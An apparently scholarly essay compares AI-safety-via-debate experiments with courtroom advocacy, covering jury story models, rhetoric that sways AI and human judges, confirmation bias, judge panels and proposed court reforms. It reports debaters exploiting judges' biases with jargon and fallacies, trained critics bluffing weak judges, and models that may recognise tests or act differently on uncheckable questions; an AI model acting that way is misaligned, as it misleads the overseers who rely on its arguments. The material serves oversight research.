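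In Pennington and Hastie's *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), the juror then learns the possible verdicts from the trial judge's instructions and looks for the one that fits the story best. For example, a juror may have to decide whether being "pinned against a wall" counts as being unable to escape, which matters for self-defence. If the story lacks something the verdict requires, the juror should acquit.

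Three properties determine how confident the juror is in a story. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story explains. Coherence means the story has no contradictions, fits what the juror thinks usually happens, and has no missing parts, such as a motive. Uniqueness means no other story is coherent.

In the dispute over the signature, a juror might believe that the director hurried to sign on 26 February to avoid the price rise. The supplier's lawyer says that the director missed the deadline and backdated the contract. Both stories are coherent and give the director the same motive, so neither is unique. When the buyer's lawyer shows that the e-mail of 2 March was about the maintenance agreement, the supplier loses the main evidence that its story explained.

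Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, studied people drawn from jury pools. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories of what happened but understood the verdict options in much the same way. In a later memory test, people were more likely to say they recognised sentences that fitted the story behind their own verdict, including sentences that had not been in the evidence. But they might have chosen a verdict first and then made up the story to justify it.

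Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories cause verdicts by changing only how easy each story was to build. They played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements. Each side's statements came either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order in which the original witnesses gave them (witness order). The table shows how many students voted to convict.

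| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The students heard the same hundred statements in every version, but the conviction rate varied by 47 percentage points. The rate hardly varied when both sides used the same kind of order. So opposition cancelled the effect of good storytelling only when both advocates told their stories equally well. The experiment cannot show which verdict was right, and the students did not discuss the case as a jury would.

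### When is a coherent story likely to be true?

Coverage is a good guide to the truth when there is plenty of evidence that neither advocate created. A true account fits the genuine documents because the events produced them, while a liar can only prepare for documents he knows about. If the clerk's register shows that the contract arrived on 27 February, the supplier's lawyer has to add to his story that the clerk wrote down the wrong date, and each such addition makes the story less plausible.

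Completeness is a poorer guide to the truth, because an added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the director backdated the contract, and a 50% chance that, if he did, he was afraid of losing his job. The story that he backdated it out of fear has only a 20% chance of being true, but a juror may find it easier to believe because it explains why he acted. Jurors also find a story less convincing when it depends on coincidence, even though real events involve coincidences.

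Plausibility depends on what the juror already believes. At the 1995 trial of O.J. Simpson, a former American football star acquitted of two murders, the defence suggested that a racist detective had planted blood. A juror who had known police officers to lie would find this easier to believe than one who had not. Hastie and Pennington use the story model to explain racial differences between jurors, but admit that their analysis is speculative and made after the event.

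The same trial shows a risk of giving details. The prosecution committed early to a detailed account of the police investigation, and the defence then found many small inconsistencies in how the investigators described their work. An honest debater who gives a full account also gives the opponent more to attack, and a judge may treat a slip on a minor point as a reason to doubt everything else.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

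Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can change the outcome of a debate when both sides have the same facts. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. Each debater set the scene, made an argument and gave a rebuttal, without inventing facts.

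The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring** exploits people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive.
- **Verbosity** makes the speeches longer.
- **Fallacies** add flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon** adds technical or legal language that contributes no information.

Each of the 369 participants read one of 68 debates and could earn an extra 50 cents by identifying the culprit. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would win half the time when both debaters argue plainly would win about 59% of the time with rewritten speeches, and about 41% if only its opponent had them.

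The separate effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, because few participants saw each kind of rewriting. The experiment therefore supports an effect of the four methods taken together, but does not show which of them work. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so judges may have been justified in preferring them.

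The way Liu and colleagues chose the speeches probably made the effect larger. They tried every rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept only those where at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary jargon. However, training debaters also selects for speeches that sway a judge, and does so over many more attempts.

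The researchers also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so a debater facing a false choice never pointed it out. A real opponent could have done so, which might have reduced the effect. The experiment shows that a second advocate's presence does not protect a judge from rhetoric, but it did not test how well a good reply would.

Noticing the rhetoric may help judges resist it. The 88 participants who correctly said which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. However, they were asked which side had used it after giving their verdict, and people who had just voted against a side may have been more willing to call it manipulative.

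Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. This gap may not be an effect of speaking order, as Liu and colleagues treat it, because the order was fixed for each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in two others, and the first two mysteries may simply have been easier. Overall, the judges were right about 52% of the time, so they learned little about who was guilty from a six-speech debate.

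Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. This fits the difference between coverage and completeness, because a motive fills a gap in a story and is easy to suggest for an innocent person, while physical evidence can contradict a false story. This is only a correlation, so developers would have to test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence makes them more accurate.

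### People who start with the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

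The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell slightly after a consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The experiments involved 507 people, but the debate result comes from only one of the five groups. Its percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

The rise of 16 points overstates how much the group learned from the debate. The group started below 50%, so a debate that only made people doubt their answers and guess again would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, the group was about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, but groups of this size would show a gap at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time. The results favour debate but don't establish that it beats consultancy on these questions.

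Judges were more often right when they were confident. In a larger set of verdicts given after debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, but the debaters would then have a stronger reason to make judges confident, whether or not the judges were right.

Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48% after it read debates with no belief suggested to it. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a true or false belief in their instructions. Among these judges, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, but mostly strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given. Claude's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false.

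The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the judge both to respond from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. AI judges had also done worse than people in Khan and colleagues' story debates, where judges could not know the answer beforehand.

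### Looking for evidence and finding agreement

A judge who knows which answer the AI prefers may scrutinise that answer less. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes, can start before a debate begins. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied it using difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was usually, but not always, right.

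In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The model alone answered three of the four (75%) correctly. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model but did not clearly make them better judges. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave its answer by about 3 if they had read both arguments and by about 5 if they had not. People who had read both were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. Overall, however, the probabilities these people gave were less accurate by a standard measure.

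The second experiment replaced the opposing argument with independent research. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a shorter version of the paper, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They usually became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

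The freelancers treated their failure to find a mistake as evidence that there was none, which is reasonable only if their search would probably have found one. Twenty minutes of reading about surgery may not be enough. Half the freelancers also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research, but these did not improve accuracy. Experts thought only 39% of the questions they reviewed would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

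The freelancers heard no opposing advocate, and they behaved much as Fuller feared a lone official would. An opponent could have told them where to look. Recchia and colleagues therefore limit their negative results to the simple methods they tried, which did not include multi-turn debate.

They also ask for comparisons with open consultancy, which is harder to beat than the usual consultancy. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers, so trusting it usually works. When they wrote, they knew of no published test in which people supervised a leading model better with another method than with open consultancy. A judge who reads a solution before a critique is in a similar position, because the judge already knows what the model thinks. Developers can avoid this by presenting two answers without revealing which one the model would give on its own.

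### Better advocates and AI judges

Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and the computer scientist David Lillis measured how often AI judges side with the better advocate. As Suttle (2026) describes in *Judge Dread?*, they took the facts of real Irish, English and US appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Four AI models of differing quality wrote arguments for both sides. The researchers assigned these arguments at random and collected 24,000 decisions from 20 models or model versions.

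Because the assignment was random, each advocate would have won about half its cases if the judges had responded only to the merits. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

The results show how much a gap in skill can matter, but they don't show that the judges ignored good reasons. A stronger advocate may win by finding a better legal argument, and appeals that divided the original judges leave plenty of room for argument. Suttle also points out that nobody knows whether human judges would be harder to sway.

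They are compatible with the finding by Khan and colleagues that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because that experiment improved both sides. Suppose the true side wins 70% of debates between equal advocates, and the better advocate wins 70% when the merits are even. If the odds from these two advantages multiply, the true side wins about 84% of the time with the better advocate and 50% with the worse one. Self-play should keep this skill gap small.

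### Do panels correct single judges?

A court often uses several jurors, and a developer could use several debate judges. Adding judges reduces the effect of random mistakes but increases the effect of a bias the judges share. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. But if a trick fools each judge 60% of the time, again independently, it fools a majority of eleven 75% of the time.

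The errors of AI judges are strongly correlated. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had AI models choose between pairs of answers and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Repeated votes from the same Qwen model had correlations of at least 0.94 on one test, and MiniMax models had correlations of about 0.7. At 0.7, five votes carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent.

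People's votes may be less alike. When Carro and colleagues combined their participants' verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards, and to 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. They report these as the largest gains of any method. Much of the gain came from the debate itself, since individual judges were right about 61% of the time after reading one. Compared with individual judges, simple voting added a point or two and weighting by confidence added about four. The researchers calculated the group votes from existing answers rather than recruiting new groups.

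Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes after a debate. In case studies of juries, jurors who knew more had guided the rest. These groups may have gained less because nearly everyone was unfamiliar with the topics, so few participants could teach the others.

Discussion between AI judges could make them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels with a correct majority changed their minds. In panels of three that did not have to agree, judges abandoned a minority view 26% of the time when it was correct and 18% of the time when it was incorrect. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false positions may have been more persuasive, or that the copies given a false belief may have held to it more firmly.

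More varied panels did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the judges were different models with different personas. The experiment does not show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, so a developer should probably vary the judges before adding more of them.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as reported by Carro and colleagues, consider panels of judges as a defence against judge hacking. They argue that a judge's consistent errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might prevent some of this. They also warn that a panel whose members share a bias will keep that bias, and that average accuracy is the wrong test.

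Suppose a panel's majority is right about 95 of 100 equally common kinds of claim, so its average accuracy is 95%. A debater who can steer the argument towards one of the other five kinds could still win every time. In the experiments with panels, debaters had to defend assigned statements, so they could not look for the panel's weak points.

### Does opposition cancel bias or only reduce it?

The results can be read in two ways. The hopeful reading is that the more persuasive side is usually the honest one once both sides can argue. The improvement after debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment supports this, as do the earlier experiments with hidden stories. The more cautious reading is that an opponent removes only some of the judge's bias, and a debater can exploit the rest. The detective stories support this reading, but they would be stronger evidence if the opponent had been able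 to object to the rhetoric.

A rough calculation shows how the readings could both be partly right. Suppose truth gives a debater a 57.6% chance of winning, as in the study by Carro and colleagues, and rhetoric alone gives a 58.6% chance, as in the one by Liu and colleagues. The tasks were different, so the numbers are only an illustration. Multiplying the odds as before gives the honest debater these chances of winning:

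| | Dishonest debater argues plainly | Dishonest debater uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater argues plainly | 58% | 49% |
| Honest debater uses rhetoric | 66% | 58% |

Rhetoric helps each debater whatever the other does, so training will probably teach both to use it. The effects then cancel, and the honest debater wins as often as if both had argued plainly. Similarly, in the murder trial, the conviction rate barely changed when both sides switched from witness order to story order.

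When both sides use the same persuasive technique, its effects do not cancel out if it helps falsehood more than truth. Jargon may be more useful to a debater whose argument would fail if explained plainly. A liar can also give an innocent suspect whatever motive makes the neatest story, while an honest debater must keep to what happened, including the coincidences. The experimenters did not compare debates in which both sides used rhetoric with debates in which neither did, which would test this directly.

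The cautious reading fits the evidence better for now. People gained modestly from debate, reading both sides made them more sceptical without clearly improving their accuracy, and some AI judges became more attached to false beliefs. The long-winded critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was trained to win, but neither the detective stories nor the science debates involved debaters trained that way.

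## What do AI debate experiments suggest about courts?

Critics of the adversary system and researchers who test AI debate worry about many of the same things. Michael and colleagues discuss five complaints about litigation, which they take from Frank, Frankel and Findley:

- The more skilful advocate, with the better stock of tricks, may win whatever the truth is.
- In American criminal cases, the prosecution usually has more money than the defence, as well as the help of the police and forensic laboratories and access to the crime scene.
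- Advocates can keep evidence secret in order to surprise an unprepared opponent at the trial.
- Trials become so long and costly that some defendants accept plea bargains against their own interests.
- Advocates distort the facts, for instance in the way they handle witnesses.

Michael and colleagues reply that differences in skill or information may disappear if the same model argues both sides, and that long debates are much easier to run when no people have to attend. They do not claim to have answered the complaint about distortion, and they consider it an open question whether a judge who weighs two opposing versions of the facts will reach the truth.

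Courts cannot give both parties the same lawyer, but experiments with equal debaters let researchers study opposed advocacy without most of the inequality that Frank complained about. Better funding for the weaker side would not fix any errors that remain. In the story debates, where both debaters had read the whole source, judges still chose the wrong answer 16% of the time.

### Could a neutral investigator do better?

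Michael and colleagues are too generous to the inquisitorial system when they say it does not have these problems because a neutral magistrate investigates. A rich defendant can hire better lawyers and experts in France or Germany too. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), which applies both legal models to how online platforms handle abuse reports, notes that the accuracy of either depends heavily on local rules.

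Michael and colleagues also argue that AI developers cannot avoid the problems by building a neutral AI investigator. To train the investigator, developers would need to reward it directly for seeking the truth, and they are trying debate because they have no way to do that.

This argument does not carry over to human magistrates. A government can choose a magistrate with a long record of careful work, pay her the same salary whoever wins, make her publish her reasons, and dismiss her if she takes a bribe, so it doesn't have to reward her verdicts to make her honest. Most people with nothing to gain from a case would also rather get it right. A developer can't assume this about a model whose habits come from whatever its training rewarded. The developer can test the model on questions with known answers, but the model may recognise the test, or behave differently on questions too hard for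 anyone to check.

A smaller version of the problem remains with a neutral magistrate, because the officials who promote her rarely know whether her findings were true. They can see how fast she closes cases and how often a higher court reverses her, so she may learn to write findings that are hard to overturn. A higher court also tends to hear of a mistake only when the losing party complains, so the main check on her depends partly on people who want to prove her wrong.

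Even an honest magistrate can settle on a conclusion too early, which is the problem Fuller described. A court therefore has reason to let a defence lawyer challenge a magistrate it trusts completely. An AI developer has the same reason to let an investigator be challenged, and must also worry that the investigator is deliberately misleading everyone. Suttle adds that AI decision-makers would deprive the public of the accountability that makes official power acceptable among equal citizens. That would be a reason to prefer a human magistrate even if an AI one were equally accurate.

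### How a debate experiment differs from a trial

| | Typical debate experiment | Trial | Effect on inferences about courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The experimenter knows it | Usually nobody can check the verdict | Experiments can measure accuracy, but only on questions with a definite answer |
| Sides | The experimenter often assigns one debater the false answer | The parties choose to fight and can settle | Trials may involve more evenly balanced questions |
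| Client | None | A client gives instructions, shares secrets and pays | Experiments leave out settlement and confidentiality |
| Skill | Both debaters are about equally able | One lawyer may be much better | Experiments show opposition in favourable conditions |
| Repetition | Up to many thousands of debates | The parties normally try a dispute once | Habits that debaters learn in training may never develop in court |
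| Witnesses | None, only a text or a problem | People forget, lie and change their accounts | Experiments say little about testimony |
| Rights | No party suffers from a wrong verdict | A party may lose money or liberty | Greater accuracy may not justify a change |
| Use of the verdict | To measure or train a model | To settle the case | A rule that works on average may still wrong one person |

Questions that reach trial are probably harder than the table suggests. Re raises the possibility in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) that contested cases, particularly on appeal, are almost always toss-ups, because the parties would otherwise have little reason to litigate. Even carefully chosen questions can be unclear. In the story experiment, debaters rated the official answer as ambiguous or wrong about 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated from this that an ideal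 judge would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time.

Unlike trial judges, their judges also learned the right answer after every debate and could adjust their methods. The two best judges decided 36 debates between them and got every one right, although picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates their skill. Courts could give new judges similar practice by having them decide staged cases, like the filmed accident that Damaska proposed, and then showing them what really happened. Courts could borrow this more easily than any rule about advocates, and it would put nobody's rights at risk.

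The experimenters were studying how to supervise AI, so the four inferences about courts below are extrapolations from their results. Neither they nor legal scholars have established these inferences, and each needs a legal study before a court relies on it.

### When the advocates hold the evidence

An opposing debater has helped judges most consistently when they could not see the source. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, this suggests that some of the gain comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check it.

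If the same is true in court, a second advocate should add most in disputes about facts that the parties know and the court does not, and less in appeals about the meaning of a statute, which the judges can read for themselves. *Ex parte* hearings would then be especially risky when the absent party holds the documents. A government with little money for legal aid would get more accurate decisions by spending it on factual disputes first.

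The inference has moderate support, because it agrees with Milgrom and Roberts's model and with Block and colleagues' experiment on hidden facts, which used quite different methods. But one-sided argument can also sway a judge who has all the facts. In their experiment with split appeals, reported in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) also had AI judges decide each case from a summary of the facts, then showed them an argument for the side they had rejected. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed their decisions in 7% to 19% of cases. The larger open models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, changed theirs in 74% to 93%. These cases have no agreed right answer, so a changed decision was not necessarily an error. Still, a judge this easily swayed needs to hear the other side even when no evidence is missing.

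A mock trial about a filmed event could test the inference. Some fact-finders would receive the complete file, and others would see only what the advocates chose to present. Half of each group would hear one advocate and half would hear two. If the second advocate helps mainly by supplying missing evidence, adding him should improve accuracy much more among fact-finders without the file.

### Does a court need more than one reply?

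In the experiments on code and puzzles, almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from the first critique. A court might therefore lose little accuracy by reading a claim and one answer to it, and refusing further replies.

This inference is weak because the critics in those experiments were free to agree with a correct solution, whereas a lawyer has to keep arguing for her client. When Kenton and colleagues trained critics to win before a deliberately weakened judge, the critics bluffed, and letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. A lawyer with a bad case and an inattentive judge is in a similar position to those critics.

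Removing rebuttals from a transcript also measures only what the judge learned from reading them, not whether the threat of a rebuttal kept debaters honest in their earlier speeches. Michael and colleagues consider this threat important. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied could always face another round. They suggest this may be one reason judges benefited from their debates but not from the earlier ones by Parrish and colleagues, which allowed at most one refutation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

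Researchers could separate the two effects with two versions of a mock trial:

1. The advocates expect to rebut each other and do so, but the jurors read a transcript without the rebuttals.
2. The advocates know from the start that nobody will be allowed a rebuttal.

The researchers would compare both versions with a full trial. If jurors do as well in the first version as in the full trial, but worse in the second, rebuttals matter mainly as a deterrent. The researchers could also count false statements in the opening speeches. If the threat of rebuttal had been restraining the advocates, the count should be higher in the second version.

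Even a clear result would not settle whether courts should cut replies. Suttle and Lillis observe that lawyers now usually treat hearing both sides as a right of the parties, although people originally believed that it also led to better decisions. A defendant could reasonably object to losing her chance to answer an accusation, whatever the effect on average accuracy.

### Judges who stop too soon or cannot ask

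In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, about six of the wrong verdicts came after a single round. The researchers blamed some errors on judges stopping early, and they propose making judges wait for another round after the first one or after changing their minds.

However, they classified only the debates that judges got wrong, so the figures do not show that stopping early causes errors. If 30 of the correct verdicts also came after one round, six of 36 one-round debates would have been wrong, or 17%, close to the overall 16%. If only five correct verdicts came after one round, six of 11 would have been wrong, and the case for waiting would be strong.

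Jurors cannot end a trial when they feel ready, but they can change their minds for a reason that no lawyer has had a chance to answer. In the dispute over the signature, a juror might point out during deliberation that the office manager was on holiday that week. The buyer's lawyer may know that she came back a day early, but he can no longer tell the jury. A judge deciding a case without a jury can avoid this problem by telling the lawyers her provisional view and inviting them to respond, as some California courts do when they publish tentative rulings before a hearing.

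The evidence makes this worth testing but does not show that it would work. A study could ask judges to write down a provisional decision and their reasons in a staged case. A random half would then show their reasons to both advocates and hear a short response before making a final decision. The other half would wait equally long without showing anyone their reasons, so that researchers could separate the effect of the response from that of extra time to think.

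The experiments provide less support for letting judges ask questions. Michael and colleagues suspected that their judges' questions had made debate more useful, but did not test this separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that judges' questions had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary experiments with one pair of models, and that Khan and colleagues had found much the same.

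AI judges may simply ask poor questions. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested whether models could question lawyers in the manner of particular judges, to help them prepare for a hearing. The simulated questioning was promisingly realistic, but the questions lacked variety and the models tended to be sycophantic. A human judge with long experience of contracts might get more out of a witness. Heuer and Penrod's experiment, which let real jurors put written questions to witnesses, gives the courts a better starting point. Repeating it with staged cases would show whether the questions lead to correct verdicts more often, as well as making jurors feel better informed.

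### An opponent who sees what the judge misses

In experiments on code and puzzles, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. If the same holds in courts, evenly matched lawyers are not enough. Suppose the supplier's ink expert has misused a statistical test and neither lawyer understands statistics. The lawyers are evenly matched, but the judge does not learn of the mistake, so the other party may need an expert more than a better speaker.

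The judge's own checking matters just as much. Some weak AI judges checked less for themselves once they had a critic, and only noted that the critic disagreed. A trial judge could likewise record that the buyer's expert disputes the ink analysis without working out who is right. An appeal court could discourage this by requiring written reasons that address the disputed step.

The first half of this inference is close to common sense, because an adviser who knows no more than the judge has little to tell her. The second half fits Margaret Kovera's account of opposing experts, who seem to make jurors more sceptical but no better at recognising bad research. But the inference is weak as a precise rule for courts, because it rests on only five pairs of AI models, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* presents the rule as a hypothesis.

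Fingerprint evidence would make a good test because researchers can take prints from known fingers, so they always know whether a match is correct. They would first measure how often judges, defence lawyers and independent experts notice a false match when working alone. In mock trials, a prosecution expert would then claim a match, and the defence would have either just a lawyer or a lawyer and an expert. The judge's accuracy should improve most where the defence is much better than the judge at spotting false matches.

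The researchers would have to measure the advocates' abilities directly, since professional impressions of them may be unreliable. Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments and asked which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, when they would have agreed on about 90 by guessing.

### AI advocates in simulated courts

Legal scholars have so far made little use of debate experiments to study courts. Some writers have instead applied ideas from law to AI. *Law Informs Code* (2022) discusses debate as one of several areas where research on law could improve AI, and the forum post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* proposes courtroom rules for AI debaters.

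Computer scientists have built simulated trials, but mostly for purposes other than testing whether opposed advocates help find the truth. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes AgentCourt, in which AI lawyers argue against each other and learn from the exchange. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) presents SimCourt, which takes the indictment and evidence from a criminal case and produces the record of a five-stage trial, including a sentence with reasons. The paper reports that SimCourt's agents outperform people in court in many respects. It offers the system for training and reference, so strong performance does not show that the verdicts are factually correct.

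Simulations could still help legal researchers choose which studies to run with people. A researcher can repeat a simulated trial a thousand times and change only one rule, such as the order of speeches. If the change makes no difference to a range of AI judges, a study with human jurors may not be worth the money, although people could still react differently.

Suttle and Lillis come closest to using AI advocates in this way. They repeated the contests between their strongest and weakest advocates with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. This changed the winner in 11% of cases for the most consistent judge. For the least consistent, a version of GPT-5-nano that did almost no reasoning before it answered, it changed the winner in 58% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from coin tosses.

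The quality of the advocates affected the same GPT-5-nano judge's decisions less than any other judge's, which made it look like one of the best judges by that measure. Yet it changed its mind in 82% of cases after reading an argument for only one side. Suttle and Lillis conclude that a judge may seem hard to persuade because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one.

That conclusion is a warning for research on real courts. If better lawyers won no more often than worse ones in some court, its judges might be deciding on the merits, or they might be failing to follow the arguments. The Philadelphia study shows that the choice of lawyer changed outcomes, but not whether the court was responding to better evidence or better advocacy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the arguments and their order in front of human judges.

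Re, a law professor at the University of Virginia, considers what would happen if every party had an excellent AI advocate. In the best case, which he calls a perfect adversarial system, differences in money and talent would no longer matter, and the stronger position would become clear. He points out that this assumes the best arguments on each side will reveal the right answer. Readers may instead believe whichever argument they read first or last, and skilful advocacy may make easy cases look hard. The results with reversed arguments show that the worry about order is realistic for AI judges.

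Re also imagines requiring an AI tool to write a dissent from every judicial decision, perhaps before the decision becomes final. Of the court procedures discussed here, this one most resembles the experiments in which a critic reads a finished solution. Unlike those critics, who could agree with the solution, Re's tool would always have to disagree with the court.

That difference could make the dissents harmful. Suppose a judge is right in 90 cases out of 100, so the compulsory dissent argues for the wrong result in those 90. If it persuades her to change three of her ten wrong decisions and 5% of her right ones, it corrects three cases and spoils four or five. To do more good than harm, it would have to change fewer than about 3% of her right decisions. A tool that could also report finding no serious mistake would avoid many of these bad dissents. Courts could compare the two versions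 on staged cases before using either in real ones.
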